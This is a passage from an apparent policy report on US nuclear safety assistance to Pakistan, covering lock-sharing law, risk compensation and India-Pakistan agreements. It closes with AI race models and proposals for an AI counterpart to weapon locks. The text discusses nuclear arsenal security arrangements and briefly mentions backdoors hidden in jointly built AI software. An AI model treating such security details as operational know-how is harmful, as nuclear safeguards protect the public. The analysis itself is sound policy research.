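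American officials nevertheless expressed confidence in the arsenal's security. Two intelligence assessments in November 2007 concluded that it was safe under the conditions of the time. But Admiral Michael Mullen, the senior American military officer, said in 2008 that there were limits to what he knew. Leon Panetta, as director of the CIA, acknowledged that the United States could not locate all of Pakistan's nuclear weapons sites. Officials also had a diplomatic reason to sound confident, because public doubts angered the Pakistani government, whose cooperation they wanted. Even if the assessments were right, they don't show that American equipment made the arsenal safe.

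The help may still have been worthwhile. Equipment such as night-vision goggles was useful even without American monitoring, and Pakistan had strong reasons of its own not to lose a warhead. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence chief at the Energy Department, called the funds "money well spent" even though he saw little transparency in how Pakistan used them. His judgement is plausible on the public evidence, but nobody outside Pakistan can check it.

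### The American case against sharing locks

American officials debated sharing lock technology with Pakistan at least twice, after the 1998 tests and after September 2001. Many of the government's nuclear experts favoured sharing it because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that doing so would break both the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and American law.

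Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to manufacture or acquire them. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Pakistan first tested in 1998, so the treaty classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state even though it has nuclear weapons. Pakistan never joined the treaty and has no duties under it, but the United States did join, so Article I still limits what it can give Pakistan.

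It is debatable whether a lock counts as help to "manufacture" a weapon that already exists. Squassoni, in *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan* (2005), another report for Congress, notes that the negotiators understood "manufacture" broadly, to include every stage of getting a weapon. The ban on transferring "control" is less clear. The negotiators were thinking mainly of allies who might gain a say over American weapons in Europe, whereas a lock would strengthen Pakistan's control over its own. The State Department had published no legal view on which help the rules allowed. Squassoni thinks help is more likely to break the rules the closer it comes to the weapon.

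This explains why the administration found fences easier to supply than locks. A PAL has no use outside a weapons programme, whereas fences and radiation detectors have many. George Bunn, an American lawyer who helped draft the treaty, told Columbia Journalism Review that the text was unclear about whether it allowed discussions of lock technology. He was "reasonably confident" that other American laws and international commitments would prohibit them.

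The Atomic Energy Act posed a more practical problem. Most American data on the safety, security and firing of nuclear weapons falls under its secrecy rules. The president can authorize an exchange of weapons data with another country only if the exchange is necessary to improve that country's ability to design, develop or build nuclear weapons, and the country has already made "substantial progress" in developing them. When Congress added the second condition in 1954, only Britain met it. To use this provision for Pakistan, a president would have had to justify a safety measure as a way of improving Pakistan's bombs.

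Officials also had political objections. After the 1998 tests, the Clinton administration still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its weapons. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, argued that accepting India and Pakistan as nuclear-weapon states "even by implication" would break faith with countries that had renounced the bomb, and might encourage others to seek the same status by testing weapons. The Bush administration gave up on disarming Pakistan but was trying to hold Iran to the treaty. Steve Coll reported in the New Yorker that some officials feared losing leverage over Iran if the United States seemed lax about its own obligations.

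A 2002 law made it American policy to encourage India and Pakistan to set up modern systems against theft, accidents and unauthorized use by September 2003, and to work with them on this where appropriate. But Congress added that the policy should not amount to recognizing either country as a nuclear-weapon state.

Finally, some officials feared, as they had with China, that locks would reveal too much about American weapons. Sending design details to Pakistan was especially risky because Khan had already sold some of the country's nuclear secrets abroad.

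### The kill switch and the missing designs

Pakistani officials had a different worry about American locks, suspecting that any American device inside their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable the weapons. Pakistan's arsenal would then be of little use in a war with India that Washington wanted to stop.

No public evidence suggests that the United States planned such a switch, but the suspicion was plausible. Some American locks disable themselves after a set number of wrong codes, and in some weapons this sets off a small explosion that ruins the warhead. If Pakistan had bought these locks, it would have had to trust that only its own officers could trigger a device built partly to make its weapons useless. Checking this would have been difficult, because a lock built to resist examination by thieves is also hard for its buyer to examine.

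Another difficulty was that the Americans asked for weapon designs while Pakistan wanted only the concept of a lock, according to Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who worked on arms control in the military body that manages the arsenal. An engineer fitting a built-in lock would have good reason to ask for the design, but so would an American officer planning to disable the arsenal, and Pakistan had no reliable way to tell which purpose the request served.

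American statements in the following years did little to calm these fears. In January 2005 Senator John Kerry asked Condoleezza Rice, the nominee for secretary of state, what would happen to Pakistan's weapons after a radical Islamic coup. She replied that the administration had noted the problem and was "prepared to try to deal with it". Press reports later described American special forces standing ready to secure the weapons. Each report made it riskier for a Pakistani leader to tell Americans where the weapons were, even to have a better alarm installed.

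### Did Pakistan get locks anyway?

Some reports say the United States helped Pakistan with locks in 2003 despite these objections. NBC reported in February 2004 that American money was helping Pakistan develop "secret authorization codes", a phrase that experts would have taken to mean PALs. Robert Windrem, who produced that report, wrote in November 2007 that the United States had secretly provided technology and training so that Pakistani scientists could develop the locks. Pakistan says it developed them without foreign help.

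The Times article appeared twelve days after Windrem's and said the administration had decided it could not share the system. Lewis, in *No PALs For Paks* (2007), took this as a definite answer. Columbia Journalism Review read the article more cautiously. Officials cited in the article said the United States had in the past shared ideas about such safeguards but not technologies, and the Times did not make clear whether Pakistan had received any of those ideas.

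Windrem said American and Pakistani sources had told him of "table top" discussions about how PALs work. He thought it hardly mattered whether Pakistan received ideas or devices, because a country that can build a nuclear weapon can easily build a lock. Kidwai argued much the same from the Pakistani side, calling PALs a far simpler technology than warheads and missiles.

The accounts are compatible if the Americans explained the principle and the Pakistanis built the hardware. The United States very probably did not deliver finished locks, because no named official says it did and Pakistan had strong reasons to refuse them. American experts quite likely discussed the concept, since Windrem had several sources and a joint committee had reportedly been working on command codes since 2000. This would resemble what American officials told the Soviets in the 1960s, except that the discussions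 with Pakistan were secret.

Windrem and Kidwai are probably right about a basic coded switch, but their argument is less convincing for a lock that can withstand a skilled attack. American engineers spent decades improving their locks. If Pakistan built its own without detailed help, its weapons may be reliably protected against a disobedient officer but less so against thieves with time to take one apart. Neither government has published anything that would settle this.

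### Was the law decisive?

The law made it very hard to supply Pakistan with a finished lock because the device had no use except in nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty treated Pakistan as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the engineering details were secret. But the law left officials more ways to help than the phrase "legal restrictions" suggests.

The equipment Pakistan received is the best evidence that a legal objection did not stop the administration from giving help it considered urgent. According to Sanger and Broad, a legal analysis after September 2001 found that even protective gear for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme would violate international and American law. The administration later provided fences, detectors and helicopters anyway, so either its lawyers had taken a narrower view or senior officials had accepted the legal risk.

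Secrecy rules also left the United States some choice, because a government can declassify its own information. Federal nuclear scientists told the Times that the United States and Russia had both declassified warhead information to speed up their work on safety and security. Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who had carried China's request for locks to Washington two decades earlier, called the secrecy argument "nonsense" and thought any country that acquired nuclear weapons should get the technology. Squassoni observes that Congress can change domestic laws, though treaties are harder to amend.

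The United States also refused to give China locks, although the treaty recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state. Amending the treaty to remove every doubt about Pakistan would therefore still have left the fear of revealing American secrets.

The law probably limited what American experts could discuss. A scientist who risks prosecution will avoid the useful details, even if a government lawyer might have approved some of them. But even without that limit, Pakistan's own objections would have kept American locks out of its warheads. Pakistan's refusal fits Ding's theory that sharing complex technology requires earlier cooperation between specialists, but its fear of American attack explains the refusal just as well.

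### What Pakistan says it built

Pakistan set up a National Command Authority in February 2000, before the main American programme began. The authority brings together civilian ministers and military commanders and has the final say over any use of nuclear weapons. The Strategic Plans Division, a military body under an army general, runs the authority's daily work. The division draws up operational plans, develops the nuclear chain of command and supervises the laboratories' security. A force of about 10,000 people guards the nuclear sites.

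Current and former Pakistani officials say that at least two people, and perhaps three, must authenticate the codes for launching a weapon, a form of the two-person rule. Pakistan also says it has put its own PALs on its warheads. A 2007 ordinance gave the division power to investigate suspicious conduct and set prison terms of up to 25 years for leaking secrets. It covers both serving and retired staff.

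Two Italian experts, Paolo Cotta-Ramusino and Maurizio Martellini, described the screening system after visiting Pakistan in 2001. Three intelligence services and the division checked key people every two years. But the visitors learned that the organizations themselves controlled their most senior people, including scientists, who received no psychological screening. This was a serious gap in a country whose worst known leak came from the head of a laboratory, Khan. Musharraf reportedly knew of Khan's improprieties in 1999 but did not remove him until 2001, about a year after the new command authority was created. Pakistan has since tightened its rules, though outsiders cannot easily judge how it applies them to powerful people.

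The Pentagon reported in 2001 that Pakistan probably also stored its weapons in separate parts as a safeguard. This makes a sudden unauthorized launch much harder, but a thief can carry away a core of nuclear material more easily than a complete weapon. In 2008 Kidwai suggested to visiting experts that warheads might be mounted on their missiles or aircraft. If so, codes and locks matter more than they did in 2001, much as they came to matter more in the Soviet Union once crews had custody of mounted warheads.

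Pakistan also faces a conflict, which Russia mostly avoided, between guarding its weapons against theft and protecting them from attack. Gathering them at a few well-guarded sites makes theft harder but leaves India fewer targets to destroy in a surprise attack. Dispersing them in a crisis protects them from India but puts them on the road, where accidents and theft by insiders are more likely. American fences could do little about this danger, which peaks when the weapons leave the fenced sites.

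### A growing arsenal

Pakistan kept building weapons throughout the programme. In 2010, Kerr and Nikitin wrote that most public estimates put its arsenal at about 60 warheads, while two leading specialists, Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, estimated 70 to 90. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in IAS Gyan's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Agreement*, estimated that Pakistan had about 170 by 2024, close to India's 172. These numbers are rough because analysts infer them partly from how much nuclear material Pakistan can produce.

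Norris and Kristensen's range implies that Pakistan added an average of about six warheads a year between 2009 and 2024. Reports from before 2010 put its production of highly enriched uranium at 100 kilograms or more a year, enough for five or six warheads at an estimated 15 to 20 kilograms each. That production could have sustained much of the increase. Pakistan was also building reactors to produce plutonium, which can also be used in warheads.

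There is no evidence that American security help caused this growth. Pakistani officials cited India's forces and a 2008 agreement that let India buy uranium on the international market, which they feared would free India's own uranium for weapons. American nuclear security money could have freed Pakistani funds for warheads, but it was tiny compared with the $10 billion in other American aid, which could have had the same effect.

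The known accounts mention no condition that tied the security help to the size of Pakistan's arsenal. The 2002 law listed restraint in testing and deployment among American goals but did not make the help depend on them. Some members of Congress wanted to tie other aid to American access to Khan, but Pakistan refused that access and the security programme continued. The help was therefore less tied to arms limits than Cooperative Threat Reduction, which for most of its existence required a presidential certification or waiver. The administration had little choice, since Pakistan would not reveal where its weapons were and so was unlikely to agree to a count of them.

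### Contacts since 2007

The programme's later history is unclear. In late 2007 American officials were discussing a second phase with more equipment and helicopters, but Grotto and Hammer note that some people believed the whole effort ended that year. Pakistan denied reports of secret talks in May 2009. That year Finlay and Rojansky, two American policy analysts, proposed a larger programme modelled on Cooperative Threat Reduction. They wanted Washington to promise clearly that Pakistan would keep control of its weapons. They also warned against attaching political conditions to the help, which they thought had caused resentment in Russia and achieved little.

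The most recent known contact was an online workshop on "fail-safe reviews" and involved no equipment. American and Pakistani experts and officials held it on 20 and 21 May 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026). A first workshop took place in 2025, and the organizers plan another for 2027. In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own safeguards against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. The United States has done two, in 1990–92 and 2022–24.

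The American participants could explain how to run a review without discussing any weapon. One principle is that reviewers should not currently hold operational jobs in the nuclear force, so that they bring a fresh perspective. Another is that people who reveal a weakness should be assured that they will not be punished and that the weakness will stay secret. A state can use this advice without telling anyone what it finds. The participants agreed that reviews need no treaty or verification, and the organizers did not suggest that outsiders take part in a Pakistani review.

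This format avoids almost all the problems that made locks difficult, because Pakistan doesn't have to reveal a design or trust an American component. However, the United States may never learn whether Pakistan carries out a review or fixes the problems it finds. The Biden administration kept the second American review entirely classified, partly because it feared that publishing some of it would pressure other states to publish theirs and so discourage them from starting reviews.

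### The accidents agreement between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are direct nuclear rivals and have given each other no known safety assistance, but they signed an agreement on nuclear weapon accidents in New Delhi on 21 February 2007. Like the American-Soviet agreement of 1971, the *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* sets no limit on either arsenal. It also repeats the 1971 agreement's wording that each side will improve its own safeguards "as it deems necessary".

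Each government must immediately notify the other of a nuclear weapon accident that could spread radioactive fallout across the border or create a risk of nuclear war. It must also limit the radiation and reduce the chance that the other side will misread its actions. The two can use the hotlines between their foreign secretaries, who are senior diplomats, and between their directors of military operations. The agreement does not provide for inspections or sharing safety technology.

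Unlike the 1971 agreement, the one between India and Pakistan lasts five years at a time and continues only if both governments agree. They extended it in 2012 and 2017. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the second extension, which ran until 2022, in *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), and Dawn reported that Pakistan had proposed it and India had accepted by diplomatic note. Neither government appears to have announced a further extension or a lapse. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) still listed the agreement among the two countries' four nuclear confidence-building measures, so both governments may still consider it in effect, but its legal status is uncertain.

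No known nuclear weapon accident has tested the agreement. The closest case came on 9 March 2022, less than three weeks after the last announced term ended, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, so the agreement probably did not require India to notify Pakistan. But India's foreign secretary did not use the hotline to explain what had happened, although a call would have been easy and could have assured Pakistan that the launch was unintended. The incident happened in peacetime and did not escalate.

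In 2012 Pakistan proposed going somewhat further by exchanging information and experience with India on nuclear safety, mainly in civilian operations. India replied that international conventions already served this purpose. The two countries' experts have held no nuclear dialogue since that year. However, the two governments have exchanged lists of nuclear installations that they have promised not to attack every 1 January since 1992, even through repeated military crises.

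## Does making a rival's weapons safer lead it to take more risks or build more?

Critics of safety assistance can point to Pakistan, which roughly doubled its arsenal between 2009 and 2024, after years of American help with guarding it. They argue that a government that trusts its weapons more may keep more of them ready to fire, and that other governments may conclude that building a bomb brings American help. They also argue that the help may make an arsenal look legitimate, which eases the pressure on its owner to cut it. Critics of aid to Russia feared that the Russian government would divert the money, but these three effects could occur even if the help cost nothing.

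### Keeping more weapons ready to fire

The claim about readiness is an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. In the best-known study, published in 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the safety equipment the US government had required in new cars since the 1960s had not reduced road deaths. He argued that drivers were more likely to survive a crash but drove less carefully, and more pedestrians died. The effect is usually smaller. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, a group that models competition between AI developers, riskier behaviour normally offsets some but not all of the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets.

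In Peltzman's study, pedestrians bore a risk that drivers had chosen. If Pakistan chose to keep more warheads mounted on missiles, Indians would likewise bear much of the added danger.

Frketic and colleagues, the American officers who favoured assistance, accepted that it might lead a rival to take more risks. They called the conflict between safety and readiness the most widely recognized drawback of helping. A government that became more confident in its locks and flight sensors might accept the risks of greater readiness. In the 1960s, some American officials worried that locks would make a full Soviet alert more likely.

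Whether a government reacts this way depends on why it was keeping its weapons unready. A lock removes the reason for caution if the leaders feared their own officers, but it changes much less if the missiles took hours to prepare or the country had no radar to warn of an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American group that campaigns to take missiles off alert, notes that until the early 1970s the Soviet Union had no warning system that would let it put its missiles on alert. So for most of a decade after American officials described their locks, the Soviets could not have kept missiles ready to launch on warning, however much they trusted their crews.

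This example uses invented numbers to show how many more weapons a country would have to keep ready to fire to cancel the benefit of a lock. Suppose a country keeps 1,000 weapons ready, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of unauthorized use. The country should expect an average of one unauthorized use per century. Fitting each weapon with a lock that removes 80 per cent of the risk reduces this to one every five centuries. The country would then have to keep 5,000 weapons ready to return to one per century.

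If a lock removes a share *r* of the risk, readiness must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*) to cancel the gain. That factor is 2 for a lock that removes half the risk, but only 1.25 for one that removes a fifth. A weak lock that inspires great confidence is therefore more worrying than a strong one. The value of *r* also depends on how long an intruder has with the weapon. In the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, a study of how smaller nuclear powers control their forces, Vipin Narang notes that specialists have always expected coded locks to delay use rather than make it impossible.

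This calculation leaves out launches that a country's lawful leaders order. Locks don't prevent those, and greater readiness may make them more likely. Leaders who can launch missiles within minutes may act on a false alarm before anyone discovers the mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that nobody can recall a missile or destroy it in flight.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 1,000 ready weapons also bring a 0.01 yearly chance that the leaders order a launch, deliberately or by mistake, and that this chance is proportional to the number of ready weapons. The total risk is then 0.02 a year without the lock and 0.012 with it, so readiness has to rise by only two thirds to cancel the gain. If ordered launches were four times as likely as unauthorized ones, a rise of 19 per cent would be enough. The break-even factor becomes 1/(1 − *sr*), where *s* is unauthorized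 use's share of the total risk before the lock. When *s* is a fifth, a rise in readiness of more than 25 per cent outweighs the benefit of even a perfect lock.

The assumption that the danger grows in proportion to readiness is a guess. A leader fooled by a false alarm could start a war with 500 ready missiles as easily as with 1,000, so the number of missiles may matter less than how quickly they can launch. Readiness can reduce one danger, because a force that can launch quickly is harder to destroy on the ground and gives an enemy less reason to strike first. But a donor that considers only unauthorized use will overestimate how much extra readiness a lock can offset.

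### Weapons stored in pieces

The break-even factor cannot be applied to a country that keeps no weapons ready, because there is no starting number to multiply. Pakistan probably kept none ready in 2001, when the Pentagon believed the country stored its weapons in separate parts.

Peter Feaver, who wrote *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992), has argued that unassembled weapons are safer than locked ones that are ready to use. An officer who seizes a warhead without its nuclear core cannot set off a nuclear explosion, even if he knows every code. But a government with good locks may decide it no longer needs to keep the parts separate, so giving Pakistan locks could have replaced a strong protection with a weaker one.

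The reply is that Pakistan would assemble its weapons in a crisis anyway. Ding supports this by citing *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan* (2002), an account of a visit to the country by the Landau Network, an Italian arms control institute. On this view, refusing to share locks leaves the weapons without them at the worst time, when officers are moving complete warheads under threat of attack.

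The disagreement is about how much longer Pakistan would keep its weapons ready if they had locks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of unauthorized use is 1 in a million for an unassembled weapon, 10 in a million for a ready weapon without a lock, and 2 in a million for a ready weapon with one. If Pakistan assembles its weapons for one month a year and has no locks, the risk per weapon averages 1.75 in a million. Adding locks lowers it to about 1.1 if the weapons are still assembled for only one month, but raises it to 2 if Pakistan then keeps them ready all year. In this example, locks make Pakistan safer unless it responds by keeping its weapons ready for more than nine months of the year.

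Feaver's argument therefore depends on locks changing what Pakistan does in peacetime, and there is little sign that they did. In 2016, years after Pakistan said it had fitted its own locks, the Union of Concerned Scientists still listed it among the countries that kept their warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft. This is limited evidence, because warheads stored separately may still be complete, and a complete warhead is closer to use than one in pieces. Pakistan may have moved part of the way toward the readiness that Feaver feared.

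### Does help reward building the bomb?

Frketic and colleagues also considered whether help would encourage more countries to build nuclear weapons. They argued that a weapons programme takes a massive investment, which a government makes for its own reasons long before the United States would consider helping to protect the weapons. Because the help would come only after a country had built the bomb, they saw no conflict with the American policy of opposing its spread.

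This is a good answer about the country that receives the help, but not about other countries still deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Their governments can see how Washington treated the last country that built them. The worry that this will encourage them resembles what economists call moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear part of the harm. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, distinguish it from risk compensation, in which people take more risk because the act itself has become less dangerous.

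Safety help is a tiny reward, though. A government studying Pakistan's case would care far more about the sanctions Washington lifted after September 2001 than about the fences and detectors it supplied. The safety help was also secret, so it could hardly have tempted anyone before reporters began to describe it in 2004. Only North Korea has joined the nuclear powers since 2001, and its programme had already caused a crisis with the United States in 1993.

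The claim about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because governments want nuclear weapons partly for status. Frketic and colleagues acknowledged this and advised Washington not to offer help in a way that raised the recipient's standing. That is difficult, because a donor that trains an arsenal's guards is treating the arsenal as something that will last.

The legitimacy claim is strongest where the United States is still trying hard to disarm a country, as it was with North Korea in the 1990s, because the help could weaken that pressure. Washington never asked Russia to give up its nuclear weapons, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized, and the two governments kept negotiating cuts while Americans paid for fences at Russian depots. The Bush administration gave up on disarming Pakistan around the time it began to help with security, but it made both decisions because it needed Pakistani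 support after September 2001.

In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, Feaver and Niou (1996) modelled how the United States might respond to a new nuclear state, using North Korea as their example. Their starting point was that the rules against proliferation, by denying materials to countries that want the bomb, make it more likely that a country which builds one anyway will have an unsafe arsenal. In their model, the United States can keep condemning the country in the hope that it disarms, attack its weapons, or accept them and help to make them safe.

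In Feaver and Niou's analysis, the best choice depends partly on whether the American government is "purist", putting the fight against proliferation first, or "pragmatist" and willing to settle for a safer arsenal. It also depends on the other country's size, friendliness to the United States and tolerance of risk, and on timing. They separate the period before the country has a weapon from the periods after it has built one, while it is deploying its force and once the force is fully deployed. Before there is a weapon, there is nothing to make safe, and pressure or an attack may still work. An attack on a fully deployed force may bring nuclear retaliation, which makes assistance look better by comparison.

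For a small enemy such as North Korea, they used a signalling game, a model in which players try to work out from each other's actions what kind of opponent they face. North Korea prefers that the United States never attack, and the United States prefers that North Korea never deploy, whatever type of government each has. An early American promise of safety help would suit North Korea because it would suggest that Washington was pragmatist rather than purist, and so unlikely to attack. Washington therefore has a reason to keep quiet even if it expects to help eventually. This fits the advice of Frketic and colleagues to help only after the fact, but it counts against announcing a general policy of helping new nuclear states, which they wanted Washington to consider.

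The argument is deductive, so it can show what follows from these preferences but not how North Korea's leaders actually reasoned.

### When better safety knowledge raises total risk

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe have modelled a related problem, in which rivals race to deploy a powerful technology that may harm them both. They focus mainly on AI, but Stafford and colleagues use nuclear weapons to illustrate the trade-off. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion if they lost contact with him, although he knew this raised the chance of an unintended nuclear war.

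In their model, two states each have a level of knowledge from one to three and may move up a level by chance after each round. In every round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once at the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at the third level can deploy without any danger, which is the reason to wait. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* lies between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the two. A disaster gives both −1, so losing is always better than a disaster.

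Better safety knowledge makes the powerful version less dangerous. If both states were going to deploy it anyway, the race becomes safer. But if the danger was holding them back, a small improvement may be just enough to make them replace a fairly safe version with a riskier one, which raises the total risk. In an example with low enmity (*e* = 0.3), both states always deploy their most powerful version when its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, they use the weaker version even when they are level.

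Solving the model's equations with that example's settings shows how large the effect can be when two states are level at the second stage of knowledge. The weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries to use it. If the powerful version has a 22 per cent chance, both states choose the weaker one, and the race has about a 9 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If shared research cuts the 22 per cent to 20, both switch to the powerful version, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 21 per cent. The research would have to cut the powerful version's risk to about 8 per cent to make the two states as safe as they were at the start.

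Sharing safety knowledge therefore backfires in this model when states have been avoiding the dangerous version and the improvement is big enough to make them use it, but too small to offset the added danger of switching. Stafford and colleagues prove the result for cases in which the weaker version is moderately effective and not very risky. They also find that it is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who are more likely to be using the dangerous version already. This unexpectedly favours helping an adversary, since critics usually treat hostility as a reason not to help.

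The model by all five researchers, which Modeling Cooperation turned into a web app, gives a milder result. A safety breakthrough lets developers have more safety, more performance or some of both. Competition pushes them to choose performance, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. But the total risk rises only under two restrictive assumptions: the breakthrough works at every level of performance, and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely" in practice. If developers have already pushed performance as far as they can, any safety improvement reduces the risk.

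The results probably differ partly because the models allow different choices. Stafford and colleagues let a state choose from only a few versions, so a small improvement can lead to a large jump in risk. If the choices were continuous, the state could take only slightly more risk. Nuclear readiness often changes in jumps, because a warhead is either on its missile or in a depot, so their more pessimistic model may fit nuclear weapons better than it fits AI. Neither model fits nuclear weapons closely, however, because nuclear powers keep their weapons for decades and no one wins by deploying them first.

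Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety knowledge until it reduces the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of a technology safer so that states choose it instead. The nuclear equivalent would be a stored warhead. A similar logic applies to the 2003 American guidelines for Russia, which generally allowed help with guarding depots but not the places where crews prepare weapons for use.

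A donor could also ask for restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race in which the leader shares some discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The bargain can last because the laggard can start racing again if the leader stops sharing. Safety assistance is poorly suited to such a bargain because a donor that stopped protecting a rival's warheads as punishment would also endanger itself.

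Experiments have so far tested the theory's claim that competition drives risk-taking, but not whether people take more risks when the risky choice becomes safer. Stafford and colleagues predict that a state that has fallen behind will take more risks if it hates to lose and still has a fair chance of winning. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind did choose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. These results support the claim about competition.

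### What happened to the arsenals

Arsenals both grew and shrank after American help. The Soviet Union's grew several times over between the early 1960s and the 1980s. Russia's shrank in the 1990s and kept shrinking, from at least 18,000 warheads in 2003 to somewhat more than 5,000 now. If help generally led countries to build more, we would not expect Russia to have cut so deeply during the largest assistance programme. Pakistan's arsenal grew, although Frketic and colleagues hoped that helping a new nuclear state would give Washington the influence to slow or reverse its programme.

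Each case has a more obvious explanation than the help. The Soviet Union was catching up with the United States, which had far more weapons in 1962. Russia was short of money, had agreed to cuts under START and was receiving American aid to destroy its missiles. Pakistan was building against India. These causes were so much bigger than a speech about locks or a few hundred kilometres of fence that any effect of the help, in either direction, could not be seen in the totals.

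The totals are also a poor test of risk compensation, which concerns the weapons' readiness rather than their number. Soviet readiness rose in the years after the American disclosures, but Podvig's account suggests that the higher readiness was a cause of the Soviet locks, not a result of them.

Countries that received no such help also built more weapons. The United States refused to give China locks for its weapons, and China now has more than 600 warheads. India is not known to have received American help with guarding its weapons, yet its arsenal is about as large as that of Pakistan, which did receive help. This similarity is weak evidence that the help had no effect, because if it had led Pakistan to build faster, India might have done the same in response. The United States also chose to help countries that it feared would lose control of their weapons, so the recipients differed from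 other nuclear powers before any help arrived.

This evidence gives little reason to think that safety assistance makes countries build more weapons. A more serious concern is that countries may keep their weapons readier to use, especially when a donor offers locks to a country that stores its weapons in pieces. Fences around a depot raise little concern because they give commanders no new reason to take the warheads out.

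The Russian navy's records could provide a better test. At many of the navy's operational sites, such as piers, the United States improved only the perimeter. If the navy took more risks because security had improved, the time warheads spent at piers with the full system should have risen relative to the other piers. The test would have to compare changes over time because the Energy Department withheld the full system from some sites partly because warheads seldom stayed there long. Russia has not published such records.

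Internal documents could settle more of the question. A Pakistani order to move warheads closer to their missiles would strongly support Feaver if it cited the new locks as the reason, but would count against him if it cited only Indian troop movements. Papers from countries that abandoned their nuclear programmes, such as South Africa and Libya, might show whether anyone there had expected American help with safety. Experimenters could also rerun the AI race game, making the unsafe choice less dangerous for some players, to see how many more of them take it.

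## What would be the military AI counterpart of a weapon lock?

In 2020 Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI", named after the coded locks on nuclear weapons that the Kennedy administration described to the Soviet Union. At the time, he headed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the American government (Eye on A.I. podcast, 2020).

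NSCAI came close to adopting the idea in 2021. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* of its final report, the commission urged the government to fund research on features that would prevent unauthorized people from using or reprogramming an AI-enabled weapon. A table in the full chapter adds that the United States could "potentially share them with Russia and China". The stated purpose was to stop such weapons from spreading. Like the original lock, these features would control who can use a weapon, but they would not make its AI less likely to malfunction. To address malfunctions, NSCAI proposed talks in which American officials would stress rigorous testing and discuss how a conventional conflict might escalate.

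Later proposals put more weight on the risks of sharing. In January 2025 RAND, a research organization that Matheny went on to lead, published a commentary that cited the locks as a reason to work with China on AI safety, but warned that technical help could also improve Chinese AI. Three months later, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommended bringing more scientists into unofficial and semi-official talks and giving American national laboratories a key role, like the one they had in the warhead exchanges with Russia.

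### Three tests for working with a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., April 2025) is the most systematic attempt to sort safe subjects for cooperation from dangerous ones. Its criteria are whether working together would advance dangerous AI capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give the other side a chance to do harm.

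The capabilities test covers two separate risks. Joint research might make AI more powerful everywhere, or it might help the rival catch up with the leader. A government could accept one risk and refuse the other. Sensitive information includes secrets that have nothing to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers would need to know where the grid is weak. Joint work might also give one side an opportunity to do harm, such as by hiding a "backdoor", a secret way into a system, in software that the two sides build together.

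Bucknall and colleagues apply these tests to four areas of research and find two of them better suited to rivals. One is verification, which means checking a claim someone has made about an AI system. If a developer states how much computing power it used to train a model, a method for confirming that figure is unlikely to improve anyone's models. The two sides can also agree in advance on what an inspector may see. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

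The other suitable area is protocols, or written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little and do not require access to anyone's systems. The main danger is that governments may try to write standards that favour their own companies.

Shared infrastructure and evaluations look riskier. A jointly owned computing cluster could train dangerous models as easily as it runs safety experiments. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators have to draw out its best performance, and developers can use the same techniques to improve it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which produced much better answers on many tasks and later became part of how some models work. Even so, they do not advise rivals to avoid these two areas altogether.

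This analysis covers the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, and it concerns AI research in general, not weapons. Cooperation on a subject that passes all three tests can therefore do very little to prevent a military accident.

### Four candidates

Four kinds of help come closest to what the United States offered or considered offering for nuclear weapons. The table places each at one of the three levels of nuclear assistance (a general idea, equipment and training around the weapon, or a component inside it) and gives a rough judgement of how well it meets the tests.

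| Candidate | Level of help | Advances capabilities? | Exposes secrets? | Opportunity for harm? |
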